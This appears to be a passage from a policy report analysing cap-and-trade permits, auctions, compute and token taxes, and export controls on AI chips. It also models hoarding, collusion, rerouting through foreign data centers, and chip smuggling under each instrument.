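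*Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the plan's main numbers. Production may grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a robot permit costs about $200,000, and the dividend is $45,000 per person. Selling 80 million robot permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to roughly 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion. On the plan's own figures, robot permits alone would therefore cover the dividend. But $12 trillion is more than a third of America's current annual output, and the plan assumes that output will be growing by more than 80 percent a year in 2033.

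The cap is also loose. The computing power of new chips has recently grown about 2.5 times a year, so a limit of fourfold growth would not constrain anyone, and permits would be worth nothing. It would bind only if AI greatly sped up the building of chips and factories, which the authors expect. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox says the scheme caps growth at one doubling a year, though this may refer to the economy rather than to chips. If it refers to chips, the cap would already bind. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather restrict compute heavily and rely less on slowing research into algorithms, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years.

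### Giving permits away in proportion to use

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have different aims: to save energy and to help small companies and academics compete. They would leave training alone, because they fear that capping it would harm research, and cover only inference. Companies above a certain size would receive free permits each year, measured in units of power, according to the formula

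A = O × B × C.

O is the company's output, defined as the number of operations it performs. B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the government can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish violations. A company that needs less power per operation than the benchmark has permits left over to sell or save, while one that needs more must buy permits or pay a heavy penalty.

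They prove that companies would use less computation under this system. In their model, a company that performs *x* operations suffers a loss of *x*^(−*k*) from imperfect performance, and pays *a* per operation. Its best choice is

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

If permits sell for *b* per operation, the cost of each operation rises from *a* to *a* + *b*. When *k*, *a* and *b* all equal 1, computation falls by 29 percent. Free permits have the same effect because a company that uses one gives up the money it could get by selling it, as with Europe's free carbon permits.

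The proof treats the company's allotment as fixed, but the formula makes it depend on how much the company computes. Each additional operation earns the company *BC* more permits and uses up *E*, the power it actually needs. If a permit for one unit of power costs *p*, the true cost of an operation is therefore

*a* + *p*(*E* − *BC*).

A company at the benchmark pays nothing extra and has no reason to cut back. A more efficient company earns a subsidy on every operation and will do more of them. With C at 1, the total number of permits is B times everyone's computation, so if all companies double their computation, the government issues twice as many permits. The system therefore limits average power per operation but not total power.

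A tradable efficiency benchmark can even increase electricity use. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation. One uses 0.8 units of electricity per unit of computation and the other uses 1.2. The government sets the benchmark at 0.9, 90 percent of the average. In the same model, with *k* and *a* equal to 1 and neither company able to improve its efficiency, the permit market balances when the efficient company performs 173 units and the other performs 58. Total computation rises by 15 percent and electricity use by 4 percent.

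In practice companies would improve their efficiency, which is the purpose of the scheme, and could reduce total power use by doing so. A government could also base O on past use, as the EU does with a two-year average, but a company that computes more would still receive additional permits, only later. To create a real cap, the government would have to scale down all the allotments until they added up to a fixed total.

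The scheme would also do little for the small companies it is meant to help, because those below the size threshold receive no permits to sell. A company short of permits could also move its chips from serving customers to training, which is what a safety regulator would least want. Bornstein and Bedi's estimates suggest this loophole is large, because answering ChatGPT's users takes about 10^27 operations a year, roughly as many as training a leading model.

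### Taxing computation or tokens

Governments could charge for AI use without creating permits. They could tax each floating-point operation that chips perform, which economists call a FLOP tax. Or they could tax tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and that companies bill for.

In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing a percentage of the customer's bill for tokens to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. Only final consumers would pay, and small AI companies would be exempt. The cloud company running the model would check the token count. If it could not, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The money would go to the country where the customer is, even if the data center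 is elsewhere.

They argue that a FLOP tax is a poor measure of the work AI replaces. Suppose a model writes a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then halves the computation needed. The website is worth as much as before, but the FLOP tax on it falls by half, while the token tax stays the same. However, the token tax stays the same only if it is a fixed charge per token. They propose a percentage of the bill, so their tax will also fall by half if competition passes the savings on to customers.

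Irwin and colleagues concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax, and they are open to combining them. Companies could avoid a token tax by running open models on their own hardware or by underreporting hidden reasoning tokens. Outsiders cannot yet reliably check token counts.

A token tax is badly suited to rationing compute, because a developer sells no tokens while it trains a model or uses one internally. A FLOP tax would cover training and internal use. It would also reward efficiency, which saves energy but does not necessarily make AI safer.

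Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reject token taxes for another reason. They model an economy in which AI can do all essential work. Companies can copy software freely, so chips and robots become the scarce resource and nearly all income goes to their owners. The share going to AI services shrinks towards zero, so a token tax would raise almost nothing. They are concerned with inequality rather than safety, and such an economy may never exist, but their argument is a reason to charge for hardware if AI does become that capable.

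In their model, Plan A's permits and dividend are equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. But they think permits would be harder to evade, because companies have to buy them before they build anything. If a chip lasts four years and the interest rate is 5 percent, a $20,000 permit costs the same as a tax of about $5,600 a year. A company that hides its chip or moves it abroad after the first year avoids three of the four tax payments, but it cannot recover what it paid for the permit.

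This advantage depends on the government controlling the places where chips are made or installed, since the owner of a chip that never had a permit avoids the charge. New permits also don't cover chips that companies already own, whereas an annual tax could.

Taxes are easier to introduce than permits. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that governments already have the staff and legal powers to assess and audit taxes, and that the US Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes. Electricity is the easiest to measure because utilities already meter it, though separating AI from a data center's other work is difficult. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 draws perhaps 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so the tax would come to about $600 a year,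 which is too little to ration a $30,000 chip.

### Auctions with few bidders

A permit auction for frontier compute might attract five to ten large bidders. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on Plan A, defends the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He reports its forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Separate national auctions would therefore have only two or three large bidders each, on average. Letting companies bid in other countries' auctions would increase competition, but it would also let compute move to countries that the others distrust.

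In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price, usually the highest losing bid. This gives large bidders a reason to ask for less than they want. Suppose the government sells ten lots, each covering 10,000 chips. One large company wants six lots and values each at $200 million. Several small companies want six lots between them and value each at $120 million. If everyone bids honestly, the large company wins its six lots at $120 million each and gains $480 million.

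If the large company asks for only four lots, there are enough for everyone and the price falls to the reserve price, the minimum the government will accept. With a reserve of $20 million, the large company gains $720 million, and government revenue falls from $1.2 billion to $200 million. This can happen without the companies conspiring. A reserve price above $80 million would prevent it, because the large company would then gain more by bidding for all six lots.

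In New Zealand's import license auctions, each winner paid its own bid, which is the main alternative to a uniform price. That rule would make the low price in this example harder to sustain. In the uniform-price auction, the small companies can safely bid $120 million because they will pay only $20 million, and their high bids discourage the large company from trying to take more lots. If they had to pay their own bids, they would want to bid close to $20 million, and the large company could take two more lots by offering slightly more.

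When winners pay their own bids, each bidder has to guess the lowest bid that will win. Large companies can afford better forecasts, and a small company that guesses too low may get no chips for a year. A uniform-price auction, where all winners pay the same price, is probably the better choice for compute if it has a high reserve price, because small companies can bid what a permit is worth to them. If the government sets the reserve too high, some permits will remain unsold, but a government trying to slow AI development would not mind that.

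Open collusion is a bigger danger here than in most permit markets, because the same few companies would meet at every auction. They could take turns winning, and if one broke the arrangement, the others could punish it by bidding aggressively at the next auction. The government could make this harder by holding fewer, larger auctions and publishing the price without saying who bid what. A dominant chipmaker could still take most of the auction revenue by raising its own prices, as it could in an auction of import licenses.

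### Buying permits to keep them from rivals

A company may also buy permits it does not intend to use. Suppose the government again sells ten lots at a uniform price. An incumbent AI company can use five, worth $200 million each. Six rivals want one lot each and will pay $150 million, $140 million, $130 million, $120 million, $110 million and $100 million. Every lot that a rival obtains forces the incumbent to cut its prices by 1 percent, which costs it $200 million on sales of $20 billion.

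The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

| Lots the incumbent buys | Price per lot | Value of the lots it uses, minus what it pays for permits | Profit lost to rivals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | −500 |
| 7 | 120 | 160 | 600 | −440 |
| 10 | 150 | −500 | 0 | −500 |

The incumbent is $60 million better off if it buys seven lots and leaves two idle. Two more rivals win nothing, and each of the three that still win a lot pays $20 million more for it. Government revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, so officials who judged the auction by its revenue would think it had gone well.

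Hoarding is profitable here because each lot a rival holds costs the incumbent more than it is worth to the rival. The difference goes to customers, who pay lower prices when there is more competition. A company with few customers to lose would have no reason to hoard.

A limit of five lots per company would prevent hoarding in this example. Officials would need to apply the limit to whoever uses the chips rather than whoever owns them. A cloud company with permits for five competing developers may be harmless, while a developer that rents from three cloud companies could control most of the market without holding any permits. The limit should also cover resale, or the incumbent could buy the extra lots after the auction. Resale alone will not undo hoarding, since the incumbent bought the permits to keep them from the companies that want them.

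The government could also cancel unused permits. This works well for permits to build, because the incumbent would have to buy 20,000 chips to keep its two idle lots. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $600 million, ten times what the incumbent gained by hoarding. Cancellation works less well for permits to compute, since a company with spare chips can run pointless jobs to use up its permits.

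Permits that expire after a year would make hoarding harder, because a hoarder would have to outbid its rivals every year. But a data center takes more than a year to plan and build, and few companies would start one without knowing whether they would have the permits to use it. The government could sell some permits several years ahead and hold back the rest for newcomers.

Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save permits for later years, though their one-year model leaves this out. Saving worked fairly well for carbon, but it has two drawbacks for chips. Companies can hoard permits while claiming to save them, and companies that save permits for several years can then use them all at once, exceeding the annual cap just when a breakthrough makes compute more dangerous. Under Plan A's cap, companies would have little reason to save anyway, because the number of permits could quadruple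 the following year. They would rather borrow permits from future years, which a safety regulator should not allow.

### Objections to permits, and the replies

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that Plan A would let a "cadre of elites" cap the world's compute and create "state-administered scarcity rents". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* responds that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries, and that the US president can already block a model's release or take control of a company. In the discussion that followed, one of its authors called cap-and-trade "the maximally libertarian way to go about this regulation".

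Trading means officials no longer decide who gets the permits, but they still decide how many there are, which is the power Krier worries about. A dividend would also give voters a financial interest in the cap. In the competitive chip market from earlier sections, permit revenue is highest with a cap of 400,000 chips, however dangerous the chips are. People who depended on the dividend would want a cap close to that number. Alexander also worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it.

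Another objection is that companies will stay below the threshold that triggers the rules. Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, a company could divide itself into several small ones. If permits were required for individual training runs, developers could split the runs. Plan A's permits apply to every AI chip when it is built, so splitting a training run would not reduce the number of permits needed.

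A developer could instead try to avoid AI chips by linking many ordinary devices. Alexander replies that the largest training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could arrange secretly. If production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, Plan A would extend cap-and-trade to those devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

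A more serious possibility is that someone discovers a way to build dangerous AI on modest hardware, which would make permits largely irrelevant. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, breakthroughs that work with far less compute than frontier models use have been rare, and nothing in the plan would obviously make them more common. But expensive permits would make them more common by increasing the reward for needing less compute. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls had this effect on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed much cheaper methods when it could not get the best chips. Plan A would restrict some research into algorithms partly for this reason.

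The hardest problem may be getting countries to agree on their caps and keep to them. According to the review on LessWrong, there is no obvious formula for dividing robots between the United States and China, because sharing them by population would reduce China's lead and the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. For compute, caps based on existing stocks would favor the United States. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan depends on accounting for about 99 percent of the world's compute within roughly three years, using inspection systems that mostly do not exist yet.

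The plan's final safeguard is that each country could destroy the other's compute if the agreement failed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes before that point. One of the plan's authors replied that they had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but that mutual inspection would still improve on the present situation. He also accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up with the United States.

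None of these replies addresses how cheating would affect the permit market. If companies in one country suspected that another country was building chips without permits, they would resent paying for their own and press their government to issue more. The cap could collapse before inspectors had proved that anyone had broken it.

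## How does each instrument affect lawful rerouting of compute?

Companies can often avoid a cap or a fee legally. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip, or does not want to pay the fee on it, may rent one in another country, build a data center abroad, buy a chip just weak enough to escape the rule, or switch to a Chinese chip. When buyers have these alternatives, a cap and a fee that would otherwise do the same thing can have very different effects.

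### How an alternative weakens each rule

In the competitive market from earlier sections, a chip costs $10,000 and buyers take 800,000 chips if there is no rule. A cap of 400,000 chips or a fee of $20,000 per chip cuts sales in half. Suppose buyers can also rent the same chips abroad for $15,000 each over the chip's life. In the short run, foreign data centers have room for only 100,000 of these chips. In the long run, they can add as much room as customers will pay for.

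| Rule on imports | Total chips used, short run | Total chips used, long run | Long-run imports | Long-run revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Complete ban | 100,000 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Auctioned cap of 400,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | 400,000 | $2.0 billion |
| Fee of $20,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 percent revenue share | 733,000 | 733,000 | 733,000 | $2.4 billion |

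In the short run, the fee controls the total better than the cap. Under the fee, each chip rented abroad replaces an import, so the total stays at 400,000 and the government loses only revenue. Under the cap, rented chips add to the total because a company that rents abroad frees an import permit for somebody else, which is the same waterbed effect seen in carbon markets.

In the long run, the fee does worse than the cap. Nobody pays $30,000 for an imported chip when renting one abroad costs $15,000, so imports and revenue both fall to zero. The cap still leaves 400,000 chips where the government can count them, though a permit is now worth $5,000 instead of $20,000. But buyers end up with 700,000 chips under the ban, the cap or the fee, because the cost of renting abroad determines the total. A government that wants a stricter limit has to make renting abroad more expensive or block it.

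The 25 percent share causes no rerouting in this example because it adds only $3,300 to the price. But it can lead a dominant seller to reroute all its sales. In the earlier monopoly example, the share takes about $7,900 from each sale and leaves the seller with $5.0 billion in profit. If the seller supplied the same customers through foreign data centers and absorbed the extra cost of $5,000 per chip, it would earn $6.1 billion. At 15 percent, it would earn $6.2 billion from direct sales and have no reason to switch. So a revenue share may hardly reduce a high-margin seller's sales but still give it a strong reason to reroute them.

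### Renting chips that a company may not own

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad because American officials did not count cloud access as an export. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the same chips that nobody could ship to China without a license.

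Chinese companies had much less freedom to build abroad with chips they owned. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or to its foreign subsidiaries, wherever the chips end up. BIS restated this in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips that another company owned.

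The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that arrangement too. It partly keeps BIS's view of cloud computing and attaches a condition to the chips instead. Exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 200 GB300s. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies worldwide, including when a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

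The limit covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to work as one. To have 10,000 H100s without triggering it, a company would have to spread them over at least 14 unlinked sites. Such sites can hardly train one large model together, but each can answer users' questions on its own, so the limit hinders training more than inference.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat is weaker for operators that plan to stop expanding than for those that need more American chips, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some past arrangements were legal.

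Lenders reacted before the rule took effect. The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026) describes a paused loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance, TikTok's parent, would have used remotely. Spent entirely on GB300s at about $77,000 each, the loan would have bought roughly 6,200, or 31 times the new limit. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Citi and JPMorgan added export-control terms to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, an Asian operator.

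A week later, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, adds that the halt might be temporary while the companies work out how to comply.

The rule has also held up projects with no obvious Chinese customer. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September, but its banks' efforts to find other lenders to share the loan have stalled. The banks want to know whether Zankore can legally receive and use the chips. Lenders are asking similar questions about a site in South Korea intended for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea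 is not one of the five countries that now need licenses for most chips, so the doubt there comes from the limit on Chinese customers.

Another Business Times article from November 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. Moonshot may keep some access, because BIS can grant licenses and small rentals remain lawful. But the forecast suggests that renting was a main source of compute for at least one leading Chinese developer.

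Three weeks of paused loans and shipments reflect uncertainty about the rule more than its lasting effect. Asian borrowers had raised $36.9 billion for data centers in 2026 by 2 December, 45 percent more than in 2025, though nearly all of that came before the rule. AsiaOne also cites a report by the bank Natixis, which counted $48 billion of syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023, only $3.6 billion of it for projects with Chinese owners and tenants. Most of the region's data centers could probably survive without Chinese customers.

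The lasting effect may come from higher financing costs. A lawyer quoted by AsiaOne expects lenders to ask for proof of a license before they release money for chips. An operator that loses its main customer still has to pay for reserved power, construction and interest. Lenders will charge for that risk, which makes renting abroad more expensive and an import cap or fee more effective.

A government could tax rentals instead of licensing them. In the example, a charge of $15,000 on each chip rented abroad would raise its cost to $30,000 and bring the total back down to 400,000. The tax would require cloud companies to report who their customers are, but so does the November rule.

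### How far would a charge move data centers?

The same problem arises when a government charges for chips installed at home, because developers can build elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) models the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States it is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value. The last column divides the loss by 50,000, roughly the number of Nvidia GB200 chips a site of that size can run.

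| Change to an American data center | Loss of value | Loss per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | $10,900 |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | $8,800 |
| Six-month delay | $353 million | $7,100 |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | $6,800 |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | $3,600 |
| "Moderate" tariff on servers | $172 million | $3,400 |

A 25 percent charge on a $40,000 chip would be $10,000, before any tax deduction, so it would hurt a developer about as much as a year's delay. In the Carnegie ranking, a one-year delay moves the United States from the top two places to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If the United States alone imposed a charge that large, it could send a good deal of new investment abroad. A charge of $1,000 per chip would reduce the data center's value by about half a percent and probably move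 very little investment.

These comparisons are rough. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. Their model values one data center at a time, so a high ranking for Finland does not mean Finland has enough power for fifty. Developers racing to train the next model may also care more about speed than the model assumes, and would then rather pay a charge in Texas than wait for a grid connection in Germany.

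In the model, a new data center takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 months in the Emirates. The short run therefore lasts roughly two years, during which a charge falls mostly on projects that can't easily move.

Licensing can drive investment away even when the license is free. An operator that waits six months for permission loses as much as it would from a fee of about $7,000 per chip, but no government collects revenue from the delay. A country could therefore charge about $7,000 per chip and leave developers no worse off if it approved projects six months sooner.

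Collecting the charge from the chip's seller on every sale worldwide would avoid the problem of rerouting, because a developer would pay the same wherever it built.

### Chips designed to fall below a threshold

Suppose every chip above a performance threshold carries a $20,000 fee. If making a chip 10 percent slower puts it below the threshold, the seller saves the buyer the whole fee. If the fee were instead proportional to TPP, the same change would save only $2,000. A cap that exempts chips below a threshold also rewards sellers for making slower chips, and the incentive is greatest when chips above the threshold are banned outright. A revenue share on all chips has no such threshold, but the American tariff on H200s applies only to chips within certain performance limits.

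Sellers can respond quickly to new export rules. The first American chip rule, in October 2022, restricted chips based on both their computing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China the A800, an A100 with slower links and the same computing power. BIS changed the criteria a year later, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that it also began to require notice of exports of a few high-end gaming chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new criteria.

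Given more time, designers can improve features the rule does not measure, such as the H20's memory. Buyers can also adapt without new designs, as Chinese companies did by ordering large numbers of graphics cards. A fee or cap that counts every chip by its TPP would make this harder, but it would also cover many chips unrelated to frontier AI.

### Switching to Chinese chips

American rules can't cover chips that China designs and makes itself. To see how each instrument affects them, we leave renting aside and assume that Chinese companies can make equally good chips at a cost per chip that starts at $10,000 and rises by $100 with each thousand made. In the long run, with more factories and experience, the cost rises by only $50 per thousand.

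| Rule on imports | Chinese-made, short run | Total, short run | Chinese-made, long run | Total, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent revenue share | 33,000 | 733,000 | 67,000 | 733,000 |
| Cap of 400,000 | 133,000 | 533,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Fee of $20,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Complete ban | 267,000 | 267,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The ban limits China's compute the most at first, but also gives Chinese chipmakers the most business. The cap helps them less than the fee does, because the imports it allows keep chip prices down. An auction would not change this, since it only determines who gets the rent.

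The dispute over selling to China is largely about which of these effects matters more. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they spurred Chinese competitors, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. On this view, American sales slow China's chip industry by taking its customers and keeping programmers on Nvidia's software. Opponents reply that the Chinese government wants to replace American chips regardless, so sales can at best delay this while giving China more compute now.

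Estimates of Chinese output support the opponents' case, at least for the next few years. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Each has about 80 percent of an H100's computing power, so the plan amounts to some 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than BIS approved in H200s alone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output would equal 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

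Huang's market share figures are consistent with this. Chinese companies gained share partly because American law kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and they could gain it while making far fewer chips than Nvidia.

The answer depends mainly on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or manufacturing capacity. The table is based on the assumption that higher prices lead to more production. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, and a shortage of good machines and memory limits its output, then American sales take little business from it and add to China's compute. China's own limits on imports also protect its chipmakers' sales.

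The argument for selling is stronger over a longer period. Revenue pays for Chinese chipmakers' research, and software written for their chips makes it easier for customers to keep using them. If manufacturing limits eased, each customer Nvidia had lost would matter more. Nobody has measured how much today's Nvidia sales would slow the shift to Chinese chips, and the import limits make it hard to find out.

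### When several countries supply chips

A country that charges a fee on its chips loses sales to any supplier that doesn't. If another country offered equally good chips for $15,000, the largest fee buyers would accept would again be $5,000, as with renting.

American export controls currently have unusual reach. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of the "foreign direct product rule", which extends these controls to chips made abroad with American technology. This includes chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Few rival suppliers can escape the controls by doing without American technology, but strict rules give more of them a reason to try.

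If several countries did supply comparable chips, they would find a common cap easier to keep than a common fee. If two countries each charge $20,000 per chip and split sales of 400,000 chips, each collects $4 billion. If one then lowers its fee to $19,000, it takes the whole market, sells 420,000 chips and collects almost $8 billion. The other would soon respond, and the fees could fall towards zero. If each country instead auctions permits for 200,000 chips, one that broke the agreement could earn at most $4.5 billion, by selling 300,000 permits, because the extra permits would lower the price of all its permits. It would still add 100,000 chips to the market, so the countries would need to check each other's exports.

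Coordination matters even more for the machines that make chips, because no single country controls them all. The Netherlands and Japan tightened controls on exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. If restrictions like these made the cost of Chinese chips in the example rise by $200 with each additional thousand instead of $100, a complete import ban would leave China with 160,000 chips instead of 267,000. An import cap of 400,000 would leave it with 480,000 instead of 533,000.

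Supplier countries would also need a reason to stay in such an agreement when their companies are losing sales. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies give one another's infrastructure investments fast-track approval. If only countries with matching export rules qualified, a country that left the agreement would immediately lose access to faster approvals. By the Carnegie figures, a six-month delay would cost $353 million for each 100-megawatt data center, though a country with few data centers to build would lose little.

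## Which instrument gives smugglers the most to gain?

Once buyers have no lawful way around a rule, smuggling is the only way left. Smugglers get chips where anyone can buy them and resell them where they are scarce, so they profit more when the price gap between the two markets is wider. Growing demand widens that gap under a cap but not under a fee. A total ban creates the widest gap, but it can still leave a rival with the least compute, even counting smuggled chips.

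### What a smuggler weighs up

In the competitive market from earlier sections, a chip costs $10,000. A cap of 400,000 chips and a fee of $20,000 both raise its price in the restricted country to $30,000, so the wedge is $20,000 either way. A smuggler who gets caught loses the chip and pays a penalty. Smuggling is profitable on average if

w > t + π(P + F),

where w is the wedge, t the cost of moving the chip, π the chance of getting caught, P the resale price and F the penalty. American law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so suppose F is $20,000 and t is $2,000. Officials would then have to catch 36 percent of smuggled chips to make the business unprofitable.

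If buyers become willing to pay $10,000 more for every chip, the price under the cap rises to $40,000 and the wedge to $30,000, and officials would have to catch 47 percent. Under the fee, legal sales rise to 600,000 chips and the wedge stays at $20,000. Under a total ban, the wedge on the first smuggled chip is $40,000 even before demand rises, and officials would have to catch 54 percent. A 25 percent revenue share adds only $3,300 to the price, so catching 4 percent would be enough.

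Smuggling also changes the market. Suppose smugglers' costs, including the risk of getting caught, start at $5,000 per chip and rise by $100 for every thousand chips they move.

| Rule | Smuggled chips | Total chips | Smuggled, if demand rises | Total, if demand rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent revenue share | 0 | 733,000 | 0 | 933,000 |
| Cap of 400,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 167,000 | 567,000 |
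| Fee of $20,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Total ban | 233,000 | 233,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

If demand is as expected, the fee attracts more smuggling than the cap, even though the wedge starts out the same under both. Under the cap, smuggled chips lower the price to $25,000, which makes further smuggling less profitable. Under the fee, buyers switch from legal chips to smuggled ones and the price stays at $30,000. The cap attracts more smuggling only if buyers value chips at least $7,500 more than expected.

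Smugglers earn the most under the ban, about $2.7 billion, compared with $1.1 billion under the fee and $0.5 billion under the cap. Yet the ban leaves the country with the fewest chips. Smuggled chips, like chips rented abroad, add to the total under a cap but only replace legal imports under a fee. The amount of smuggling is therefore a poor measure of whether a control works. Smuggling still matters because, unlike with licensed chips, officials usually don't know who the buyers are.

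### When one company sets the price

A dominant seller takes much of the smuggler's margin. In the earlier monopoly example, a smuggler pays the open-market price of $30,000, so a cap of 200,000 chips or a fee of $20,000 leaves a wedge of only $10,000. With competing sellers, the same cap would leave a wedge of $30,000.

If demand rises by $10,000 in both markets, the wedge grows to $15,000 under the cap and stays at $10,000 under the fee. If demand rises only in the restricted country, the wedge grows to $20,000 under the cap. It also grows under the fee, to $15,000, because the monopolist raises its price in that country.

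The seller also profits from chips that other people smuggle. Under the fee, a legal sale at $40,000 leaves the seller $10,000 after the fee and its costs. If it sells the chip abroad for $30,000 and somebody smuggles it in, the seller makes $20,000. The risk of prosecution and of losing licenses may outweigh the extra $10,000, but a government should not rely on the seller's commercial interest to stop the trade.

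### Legal trade as cover

The price wedge suggests that allowing more legal sales will reduce smuggling. But *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973), the field's founding paper, concludes that smuggling is certain to make a country worse off only when it exists alongside legal trade. When both continue, the price stays at the legal level and the smugglers' expenses are wasted, whereas buyers may at least get a lower price if smugglers replace legal importers completely. In the fee example, the government loses $3 billion in revenue, of which smugglers keep $1.1 billion as profit and the other $1.9 billion covers their costs and risks.

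Later economists, including Mark Pitt, studied firms that import some goods legally to disguise the goods they smuggle. Pitt's *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (1979) observed that illegal transactions made up a large part of many developing countries' foreign trade. Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, in *Smuggling, Camouflaging, and Market Structure*, find that such camouflage lowers the market price, so stricter enforcement can reduce welfare. Their model fits evidence on American cigarette smuggling from 1975 to 1982. But it treats cheaper goods as a benefit, and a government trying to deny chips to a rival would not.

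Under this theory, legal chip sales make illegal ones harder to recognise. If no H200 may go to China, any H200 in a Chinese data center is evidence that somebody broke the rules. Once officials have licensed some, they have to establish whether each chip they find was licensed. Licensed sales can also bring in questionable intermediaries. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license records in November 2026, it said that Nvidia's requests included plans to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to reach Chinese customers. The committee suspected these companies but did not say that they had smuggled the chips in those requests.

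A cap would attract more smuggling than a ban only if legal trade provided very effective camouflage. In the example, even if legal trade removed the smugglers' entire starting cost of $5,000 per chip, they would bring in 133,000 chips under the cap, compared with 233,000 under the ban.

### Missing imports in China

The best measurement of how evasion responds to a charge comes from Chinese tariffs. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) compared what Hong Kong reported exporting to China, product by product, with what China reported importing from Hong Kong. It treated the gap as a sign of evasion and found that the gap grew by 3 percent for each additional percentage point of tax. Compounded, the gap would be about twice as large for a product taxed 25 points more heavily.

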